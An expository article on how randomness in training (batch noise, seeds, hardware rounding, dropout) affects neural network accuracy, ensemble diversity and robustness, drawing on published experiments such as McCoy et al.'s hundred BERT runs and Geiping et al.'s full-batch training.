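# Randomness in Training and Diversity among Models as Sources of Robustness

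## What training randomness, diversity and robustness mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A laboratory example may have a few thousand, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions or more. Training is the search for weights that make the function do some task well. Several parts of that search are random, so two networks with the same design and the same training data come out different, sometimes in ways that an average score doesn't show. These differences may be useful, though engineers mostly treat them as a nuisance. If a dozen networks make different mistakes, a vote among them can be right more often than any one of them. A mixed population may also survive a shock that would ruin a uniform one, as biologists have long held about living things. Whether this is also true of neural networks depends on how the networks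 differ and what they have to withstand.

### Gradient descent and where chance comes in

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats:

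w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η (the learning rate) for the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a batch, a small random sample of the examples. Gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the true gradient, and it changes from batch to batch. The main experiment in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) used batches of 512 images from a training set of 50,000. One pass through the data, or epoch, therefore took 98 steps, and a full run of 500 epochs took about 49,000. Researchers keep validation and test data out of these steps. They use validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate, and test data to estimate how often the finished model will err.

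Developers usually train large models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data, in which a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage on narrower data that starts from the pretrained weights. Several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model therefore share almost all of their starting weights, so fewer sources of randomness can make them differ.

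Training from scratch starts by setting the weights at random, typically from a bell curve around zero. If all the weights in a layer started equal, its units would receive equal corrections and never learn to compute different things. The program also shuffles the data, often before every epoch, which determines which examples share a batch. Augmentation changes the examples at random, for instance by flipping an image. Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training, which according to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) is somewhat like training many networks with different architectures in parallel. All these random choices come from a number generator, and its starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence it produces.

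Hardware introduces randomness that no seed controls. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^17 and then subtracting 10^17 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) add partial sums in parallel, and the result depends on the order in which those sums are combined. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) removed every other source of randomness, and their networks still disagreed with each other. Using an ordinary processor (CPU) eliminated the disagreement. Summers and Dinneen could switch off the nondeterministic GPU routines they used, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%.

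In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, training amplified any disturbance, so the source of the randomness hardly affected how much the final networks varied. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each source. The networks reached about 90% accuracy. In every condition, including when only GPU rounding varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. Summers and Dinneen then changed one starting weight by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. After three epochs, the altered run's accuracy differed from the original run's by ten percentage points, and over many such runs the final spread was nearly as large as when everything was random.

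That does not always hold. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, replicated the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, got a different result for image generators, which they scored by the statistical distance between generated images and real ones. Training with new seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.44 around an average score of 34.7. Repeating training with the same seed gave a standard deviation of only 0.047, even though hardware rounding alone had pushed the weights apart by 5% to 6% of their overall size.

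### Three kinds of variation

Within a single training run, gradient noise and dropout perturb one set of weights, and the result is one network. If the noise helps, it does so by leading that network to better weights, because the run doesn't produce a population of networks to select from or whose outputs could be combined by voting.

Repeated runs with different seeds give a population of models, which someone can combine into an ensemble or narrow to the single best. Keeping only the best often gains little. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing nothing but the seed. They averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, and the best passed 95%. But when Jordan split the test images into halves, the top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so almost all of their apparent advantage was luck with particular images. Seeds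 mattered more when Jordan fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. Over 1,000 repeats each, Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy at 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, so trying several seeds and keeping the best is worthwhile with the larger one.

Evolutionary selection requires that winners leave copies, that the copies inherit what made them win, and that new changes arise among the copies, so that improvements add up over generations. Picking the best network from each new batch of random seeds doesn't meet these requirements, because the new networks inherit nothing from the last batch. Some search methods do meet them by copying and altering the weights of successful networks, so they differ from retraining even when the networks in both cases are called a "population".

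Comparisons with biology can obscure the difference between training randomness and diversity. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental, 2026) compares an ant colony choosing a nest site to a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, each grown with its own random choices. The paper treats the ants as genetically identical. They differ by chance in what they explore and how they respond, and the colony pools their judgments. Because these differences are not inherited, the colony belongs with the reseeded networks.

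### Robustness to what

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word "robust" is incomplete unless one specifies what should stay stable, what changes, over what range it changes, and how much loss is tolerable. Five disturbances matter here for a model's performance.

Retraining is the mildest of these changes. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) defines robustness as little variation in performance across runs and measures it with 186 experiments of 100 seeds each. Some models that did well on average occasionally had very bad runs. Average performance did not predict stability among image classifiers, but the two were moderately correlated among models that forecast time series.

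Distribution shift is a change in the inputs. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched ophthalmologists at diagnosing an eye disease but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because of poor lighting. An attack is a change that somebody designs to cause an error. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a small sticker that makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Hornischer's framework also covers changes to the weights, requiring that a model behave the same when its weights change slightly. Physical damage removes parts of the system, as when a robot loses a leg or an animal loses cells.

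Success against one of these is little evidence of success against the others. In Jordan's results, retraining moved a network's true accuracy by a standard deviation of only 0.034 points on ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. The ordinary test gave no sign of this larger variation. This is an example of underspecification, where the training data do not determine which of many equally accurate models training produces.

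Improving one kind of robustness can reduce another. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data, which helps against attacks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines its effect under distribution shift when a misleading cue is correlated with the right answer. In a standard set of bird photographs, for example, waterbirds mostly appear against water, so a classifier can rely on the background. Adversarial training can strengthen that reliance, which lowers accuracy on waterbirds photographed over land. In the paper's analysis, however, training against attacks that limit the change to each input feature separately can weaken the reliance when the cue is only moderately correlated with the answer.

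### Why correlated errors limit an average

Suppose M models each predict a number. Each error has variance s², a measure of its scatter, and each pair of errors has correlation r, so that the covariance of any pair is r·s². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are M variances and M(M−1) covariances, and taking the average divides the total by M²:

Var(average) = [M·s² + M(M−1)·r·s²] / M² = r·s² + (1−r)·s²/M

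Adding models shrinks only the second term, because the first does not contain M. With ten models and s² = 1, the two terms sum to 0.10 if errors are independent (r = 0). If r = 0.6, they sum to 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, about the same as one and a half independent models would give.

| Correlation r | M = 3 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
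| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

At r = 0.6, going from ten models to a hundred barely reduces the scatter of their average. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves the same identity for random forests and gives two reasons why some scatter remains however many trees are averaged. The trees reuse the same training examples, and they independently arrive at similar rules. The second effect persists even when the trees share no examples, so splitting the data among them would not remove it. The formula covers only scatter, so it misses errors that all the models share, such as every model guessing two units too high.

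A rough calculation shows that the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen make correlated errors. If two classifiers each erred independently on 10% of images, both would be wrong on 1% and exactly one would be wrong on 18%. Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on only about 10.7%. Since the two error rates add up to 20%, both networks must have been wrong together on at least 4.6% of the images, more than four times the independent figure.

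More diversity is not always better, though. For squared error, the error of the averaged prediction equals the average error of the members minus the spread of their predictions around their own mean. Suppose the true value is 10. Predictions of 12 and 14 have squared errors of 4 and 16, which average 10; their spread is 1, so the combined prediction of 13 has a squared error of 9. Predictions of 8 and 14 have the same two squared errors but a spread of 9, so their average, 11, has a squared error of only 1. But making the members less accurate can also increase the spread, and their higher average error may then cancel the gain. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends this decomposition to many other measures of error and concludes that diversity should be traded off against the members' own accuracy rather than maximised.

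The same logic applies to voting. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of inputs and the majority decides. If the failures are independent, at least two models fail together on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8% of inputs. If the three always fail together, as in a complete monoculture, the vote fails on 10% of inputs, the same as a single model.

In the cases in between, a majority vote can do no better than a single model, or even worse. Suppose no model fails on 80% of inputs, and each of three models fails half the time on the other 20%, independently of the others. Each model then fails on 10% of all inputs. The majority vote is also wrong on half of the hard inputs, so it fails on 10% overall, even though all three models fail together on only 2.5%. If the hard inputs are instead 12.5% of the total and each model fails on them 80% of the time, each model still fails on 10% overall,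 but the vote fails on 11.2%. Voting helps on inputs that most models get right and hurts on those that most get wrong.

Jordan's finding that networks make "approximately independent" errors applies to pairs of images, not pairs of networks. About 64% of the 60,000 networks misclassified one CIFAR-10 test image and about 39% misclassified another, and whether a network got the first right gave practically no information about whether it got the second right. But the same images were hard for every network, so averaged over the whole test set, reseeded networks still misclassify the same image much more often than they would if their errors were independent.

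### The biological idea

Hiesinger and Hassan (2018), in *The Evolution of Variability and Robustness in Neural Development*, define robustness as the ability to tolerate perturbation and write that evolutionary robustness requires variability among individuals. A disease that kills most of a varied population may spare the few with some unusual trait. If the trait is heritable, the survivors pass it on and the next generation tolerates the disease better. Selection and inheritance act on the differences among individuals in a way that protects the population, but not the individuals that died.

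Biological variation can also arise without genetic differences. Identical twins have measurably different brains, and Hiesinger and Hassan attribute part of the variation among genetically identical animals to noise in development, including random collisions of molecules. Such noise can help an organism grow reliably. Experimenters can keep killing half of the cells in a fruit fly's developing eye and still get a normal-looking eye, because random recruitment and cell death are already part of how it grows. A network retrained with a new seed is more like a twin than a mutant, because the training procedure is the same and only the random events differ. Networks that differ internally but score alike also resemble what biologists call degeneracy, in which different internal structures produce the same function.

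Where variation is said to bring robustness, there are four questions to ask: what varied (the noise inside a run, the seed, or something that copies inherit), which disturbance the researchers tested, whether the members failed on different inputs or merely had different weights, and what the researchers gave up to get the variation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that, in pretraining language models, changing only the data order or only the starting weights gives most of the benefit of averaging. Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, so they compared two models of 300 million weights with one of 600 million.

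## Training a network without gradient noise

Engineers accept gradient noise because small batches save computation. Many also came to believe that the noise improves the network by leading it to weights that work better on new data. If they are right, full-batch training, which computes the exact gradient at every step, should produce worse networks no matter how much compute it uses.

### Flat and sharp minima

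The best-known evidence for this belief came from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks to classify images or speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped falling. Both batch sizes gave at least 98% accuracy on the training data, but the small-batch networks did better on the test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

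The networks also differed in how sensitive they were to changes in their weights. Keskar and colleagues allowed each weight w to change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the combination of changes that raised the training loss most. They measured the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For one CIFAR-10 network, it was about 29% after small-batch training and 707% after large-batch training. Weights lie in a flat region if such changes barely raise the loss, and in a sharp region if they raise it a lot.

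The proposed explanation runs as follows. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights from the loss on training data. Weights at the bottom of a narrow valley in the training loss may therefore sit partway up the wall of the corresponding valley for new data, while in a wide valley the same mismatch costs little. Gradient noise helps by shaking the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one. (Evolution strategies, which search with randomly perturbed copies of a network, also tend towards flat regions, but they don't rely on gradient noise to get there.)

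This evidence is correlational, and some of it fits the explanation poorly. When Keskar and colleagues added data augmentation or adversarial training to their large-batch runs, the accuracy gap shrank but the networks still ended in relatively sharp regions. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network's loss should jump when it escapes from a valley, but that training curves show no significant jumps once a run has reached a minimum. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) instead attributes the gap at moderately large batch sizes to a learning rate and number of steps chosen to suit small batches.

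Flatness is also hard to define. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs the same but changes how steeply the loss rises with each of those weights. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different sharpness scores.

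### How noise that averages to zero can change the result

One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual name for gradient descent on random batches, can be written as a full-batch step with noise added:

w ← w − η · [∇L(w) + ξ], where ξ = ∇L_B(w) − ∇L(w)

Here ∇L_B is the gradient on the current batch and ξ is the gradient noise. At any fixed w, the noise averages to zero over the batches of an epoch. Its effects don't quite cancel during training, because each batch's gradient is computed after the previous batches have moved the weights.

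Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated what remains. Suppose an epoch has m batches, with losses L₁ to L_m, and average the result over every order in which the batches could come. For small steps, the epoch then has nearly the same effect as moving smoothly downhill on a modified loss:

L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) · Σ ‖∇L_k(w)‖²

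The added term is the step size divided by four, times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. It acts as a regulariser, a penalty that steers training towards some solutions rather than others, usually in the hope of better performance on new data. This one is called implicit because nobody writes it into the program. It has two parts:

(1/m) · Σ ‖∇L_k‖² = ‖∇L‖² + (1/m) · Σ ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖²

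The first part is the squared length of the full gradient. It arises even without noise, because the steps have a finite size, and *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) analyses it for full-batch training. The second part is the average squared size of the gradient noise, which penalises weights at which the gradients differ between batches. When batches are much smaller than the training set, this part is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves it.

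Suppose a network with one weight is trained on two batches, whose gradients at w = 0 are +3 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so full-batch training stops there. But the mean squared batch gradient is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, so the penalty is 9/4 times the step size, all of it due to noise.

A short calculation shows how the penalty moves the weight. Let η = 0.1, and suppose the gradient is 3 + 2w on the first batch and −3 + 4w on the second. Starting from w = 0, a step on the first batch moves w to −0.3, where the second batch's gradient is −4.2, and the next step moves w to 0.12. In the opposite order, w moves to 0.3, where the first batch's gradient is 3.6, and then to −0.06. The average of the two results is 0.03. At w = 0.03 the batch gradients are 3.06 and −2.88, and their mean square is 8.83 instead of 9. On average, SGD has moved to a point where the loss is slightly higher and the penalty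 is smaller. If both gradients had risen at the same rate, the two results would have averaged to 0, because the penalty's effect depends on how the noise changes with w.

Smith and colleagues tested the formula by adding the penalty to the loss of an image classifier and training it on CIFAR-10 with very small steps, which provide almost no implicit penalty. The added penalty raised test accuracy and worked best at a strength of 2⁻⁶, which was also the best step size for ordinary training. They also tried taking several small steps in a row on each batch, which according to their formula weakens the implicit penalty. With 16 steps per batch instead of one, the best accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. They concluded that the benefit comes from the finite size of the steps and not from randomness as such.

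Smith and colleagues state two limits of their derivation. It describes the average over batch orders, not any single run. It also assumes that the step size times the number of batches is small, which they call an extreme approximation because an epoch usually has many batches.

Wu and colleagues replaced the noise from batch sampling with noise from other probability distributions, including the Gaussian bell curve. The substitutes regularised training about as well, provided that they had the same size and covariance as the original noise. Covariance describes how much the noise varies along each direction in weight space and how the variations in different directions are correlated.

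### Full-batch training with an explicit penalty

If the penalty is what makes small batches useful, adding it to the loss should make the noise unnecessary. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They put all 50,000 training images in every batch, but at first kept augmenting them with random flips and crops. The changes in the table below are cumulative.

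| Training method | Passes through the data | Weight updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Explicit penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

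The first full-batch run did badly partly because it made so few updates. Extending it helped, but the loss kept jumping and then recovering. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit, here 0.25, so that no single update can move the weights very far. With clipping, the training loss fell to about the level SGD reached. The next change was to add the penalty from the formula above, computed on blocks of images that were never reshuffled. The other was to raise the learning rate, which helped only once the penalty was in place.

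Geiping and colleagues closed 18 points of the original 20-point gap before they added the penalty. Most of the apparent weakness of full-batch training therefore came from difficulty in lowering the training loss, and only about two points depended on regularisation. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already applies the penalty implicitly.

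Random augmentation also adds noise, so Geiping and colleagues removed it too. They drew ten augmented versions of each image before training and kept them fixed, so the starting weights determined the whole full-batch run, apart from rounding. Full-batch training on this enlarged set reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. With no augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD on its default settings and 90.07% for SGD after further tuning. Augmentation therefore added about six points because it supplied more varied images, not because it was random.

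A network can reach the accuracy of well-tuned SGD on CIFAR-10 without gradient noise, so a theory that explains this accuracy by randomness alone must be wrong. The same settings also worked for three other, larger classifiers. On a fifth, VGG-16, full-batch training reached 93.91% and SGD reached 94.42%, a difference smaller than the spread between SGD runs.

Geiping and colleagues removed the randomness of SGD but kept its bias, because their explicit penalty still measures how much the gradients from small blocks of images differ. Their counterexample therefore doesn't rule out an effect of small batches on what a network learns. Their plots of the loss along random directions show that clipping and the penalty led to flatter regions than plain full-batch training did, so flatness may still matter even if noise isn't needed to find it. Their accuracy figures come from ordinary CIFAR-10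 images, so they don't show whether networks trained with and without gradient noise would do equally well under distribution shift or attack.

Training with SGD's noise also takes much less computation. The full-batch runs needed ten times as many passes through the data, each with extra computation for the penalty, and the fixed enlarged set made every pass ten times as long. Geiping and colleagues recommend SGD for most practical purposes. Cruder forms of noise did not match its benefits. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient under the original settings lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and noise that multiplied the gradient raised accuracy only to 79.25%.

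### When every example is new

All these experiments used the same training images hundreds of times. Language models have often made a single pass over a very large collection of text, so almost every batch is new. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared the two situations in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and on a synthetic CIFAR-10 with five million images. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text.

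When the networks saw a small subset of the data repeatedly, large-batch runs showed the familiar pattern of improving faster at first but then levelling off at a higher loss than small-batch runs. When the data were new (or, for ImageNet, when training was limited to ten augmented passes), larger batches had lower loss at any given number of steps.

That comparison favours large batches in one respect, because after the same number of steps, a run with a batch size of 512 has used eight times as much data as one with a batch size of 64. Vyas and colleagues chose it because they wanted to know whether noise improves where training ends up, not which batch size is more efficient. If noise led to better weights that exact gradients couldn't find, small batches should eventually have done better even in this comparison.

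Vyas and colleagues also tested whether noise changes where training leads. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, with a delay. After a switch to larger batches, the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer differed from those of an always-large-batch model about as much as they differed between two always-large-batch models with different starting weights. Small batches seem to have taken these networks along roughly the same path as large ones, with more jitter.

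For a simple bowl-shaped loss with noise of constant size, Vyas and colleagues prove that the average noisy path is exactly the noiseless one. This agrees with the two-batch example above, in which the drift disappears if the noise is the same everywhere. Real networks don't meet that condition, so the evidence for them is experimental. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, still improved some of the single-pass runs, so regularisers can help even when data are never repeated.

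In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words), using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. All four optimisers they tried did best at the smallest batch size. But every run used the same amount of data, so the runs with the smallest batches took thousands of times as many steps as those with the largest. The result therefore doesn't contradict that of Vyas and colleagues. An exact step is better than a rough one, but many rough steps can do as well as or better than fewer exact steps on the same data.

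Earlier researchers had often found small batches poor or unstable for language models. Marek and colleagues trace much of this to a decay rate in Adam, the usual optimiser for these models. Adam scales each weight's step by a running average of its recent squared gradients, and the decay rate sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. At 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 13.5 steps. That is roughly 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but only about 14 with a batch of one, too few for a reliable average. Keeping the same span in tokens with a batch of one requires raising the rate to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. With the rate adjusted this way, batches of 16 and 32 matched batches of 128 and 256 under conditions where they had previously lagged. Vyas and colleagues also used Adam for their language-model runs, so its settings may explain part of the small-batch disadvantage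 in those runs. But their image runs on the synthetic CIFAR-10 used plain SGD with momentum and showed the same pattern.

Training with small batches was also less sensitive to badly chosen settings. With a batch of one, the loss stayed near its best across the whole range of learning rates and decay rates that Marek and colleagues tried, whereas with large batches it rose steeply as these rates moved away from their best values. They suggest that training with large batches involves fewer steps, so each step must be longer, and a long step depends on a good estimate of the loss far from the current weights. This robustness is useful, but it is a property of the training procedure, not of the finished network. They advise using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which on a large cluster can still mean millions of tokens.

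Later work on large models likewise treats noise as a problem to manage. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the gradient noise scale in 433 training runs. This scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A larger batch makes each step noticeably better when the scale is high, but mostly wastes compute when it is low. The scale reached about a million tokens for language models but only hundreds of images for image generators. It is a rough guide, and tended to overestimate the efficient batch size for classifiers and underestimate it for models that generate text or images.

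Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, found that gradient noise grows as the weights move away from their starting values. They measured this by displacing the weights of untrained models in random directions, so the growth during real training may differ. But when they trained models of up to a billion weights with a schedule based on this finding, which enlarges the batch as the weights move, the loss was lower than with either a fixed small batch or a fixed large one on the same number of tokens. The schedule also took under a tenth of the steps of the small-batch runs. These results suggest that gradient noise late in training was not improving the models, since reducing it did not harm them.

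### Dropout and repeated data

The effect of dropout, which turns off random units during training, also depends on whether data are repeated. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, a family of text-generating models, in a single pass over the data with dropout rates of 0, 10% or 30%. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, which other researchers had proposed to help networks fit their data, was also worse than using none.

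Liu and colleagues also tried to edit particular facts that BERT had learned. One of their two editing methods succeeded more often on models trained without dropout, and the other showed no clear difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, because any one copy may be switched off. Such redundancy might protect a network against damage, but they tested only how easily they could edit the facts.

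However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now routinely repeat training data, rather than making a single pass, because they are running out of human-written text. In the paper's experiments, the loss of ordinary language models on new text rose slightly at 8 repetitions and sharply beyond 64. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, deteriorated from 4 repetitions onwards and were worse than ordinary models at 32. Dropout hurt performance when the data were repeated only a few times but greatly reduced overfitting when they were repeated often. With strong dropout, the mixture-of-experts models outperformed ordinary ones even at 64 repetitions.

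Randomness in the data follows the same pattern. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested a method that splits words into tokens differently on each pass through the text, so a repeated passage is never quite the same. The method raised the loss at 1 and 4 epochs and lowered it at 8 and 16. They also estimated that a second epoch was worth nearly as much as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight.

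Models may tolerate more repetition of text on narrow subjects. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), accuracy on math problems rose until a limited set of math text had been repeated about 50 times, then fell sharply. The paper argues for applying noise selectively, according to how predictable each token is, instead of dropping parts of the input uniformly.

Noise regularises when a network sees the same data often enough to start memorising them, so that its training loss falls well below its loss on new data. Jha and colleagues found that at high repetition the training loss approached zero while the loss on new text climbed, so dropout had overfitting to prevent. Vyas and colleagues likewise found an advantage for small batches when GPT-2-small trained on a repeated subset of about 100 million tokens. When nearly every example is new, the two losses stay close together, and the only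 reason to accept gradient noise is that small batches take less compute, a benefit dropout does not offer. Networks that must keep learning as their data change are a separate case, in which randomness can restore the ability to learn. Even when noise regularises, it is a poor substitute for more data, since none of the methods that Jha and colleagues tried fully matched training on the same amount of text without repetition.

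## Training the same model again with a new seed

The seed helps determine which of many possible networks a training run produces. Networks that differ only in their seed score about the same on test data, but some behave very differently on other inputs. Engineers usually treat such networks as interchangeable because their test scores are similar.

### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. In this task, the model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

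On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. This fails when word order matters. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. HANS has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. Across all examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

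The models varied less on some other unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Every model scored at least 93% in the broad categories where shortcuts give the right answer. With passive sentences, no model got more than 4% of examples like this one right: "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers.

Other researchers had already seen large differences between seeds on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on ordinary test data but ranged from almost 0% to over 90% on a different kind of test. The BERT result showed that this can also happen with natural sentences that weren't chosen to mislead the model.

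Model size also matters. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) gives HANS scores for six sizes of BERT. The four smallest, with up to 42 million weights, stayed within about two points of chance and hardly varied between runs. The 110-million-weight version averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over 16 runs, and the 340-million-weight version averaged 77.8%. Seeds apparently start to matter once a model is large enough to learn something better than the shortcut. The training program also affected scores, since the 110-million version averaged only 54% with a different one.

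### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline, their term for the full procedure for training and validating a model, is underspecified if it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

One of their examples, an epidemic, shows how this can happen. In a simple model, each infected person infects others at a rate β per day and recovers at a rate γ, so cases initially grow at the rate β − γ. If the early counts grow at 0.1 per day, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 fit them just as well as β = 0.15 and γ = 0.05. The first pair implies that the epidemic will eventually infect about 58% of the population, and the second about 94%, because the final size depends on the ratio of β to γ, which early growth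 doesn't determine.

A model can also fail on new inputs because the training data reward a shortcut, so every model that scores well uses it and a new seed won't help. With underspecification, the data are also compatible with a better rule, but only some runs find it. Repeated training helps a developer tell which problem they have. The swapped sentences look like underspecification, because some BERT models handled most of them and others handled none. The passive sentences don't, because every run failed on them, although that failure could come from the pretrained weights the runs shared rather than from MNLI.

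McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many low points that BERT is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They propose using models with stronger built-in biases toward some solutions, or training sets that cover more kinds of sentences.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in speech recognition. They adapted a speech model with about two billion weights to 460 hours of clean English recordings, once with each of six seeds. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the held-out recordings did worst.

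All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected only data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues then retrained the model without dropout on four of the seeds, and at least 78% of the variation in their main measures remained. Data order was therefore probably the main cause of the variation, though they did not control GPU rounding.

Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, greatly reduced the seed's influence. But its influence grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of the same kind of clean speech. This suggests that variety in the data matters more than quantity, though a direct comparison of the two was inconclusive. The seed's influence also grew when training lasted three epochs instead of one.

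### Where retraining changes little

Seeds matter much less on standard image tests. Jordan found that lucky seeds do no better on fresh images, but this holds only if training runs long enough. After 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, so some really were better than others. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was only 0.033 points.

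The test scores of the fully trained networks still had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Jordan traces this to a property of repeated training called calibration: if 35% of the networks call an image a cat, about 35% of such images really are cats. Suppose there are only two classes, and a share q of the networks call a certain image a cat. The image is a cat with probability q, so the expected share of wrong answers is

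q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Whether a randomly chosen network gets the image right has variance q(1 − q), exactly half the expected error. If errors on different images are independent, their variances add, and on a test of n images

Var(test accuracy) = error rate / (2n)

For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.05/20,000), or 0.16 percentage points. Scores would vary this much even if all the networks were equally good. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and found that it predicted the spread closely.

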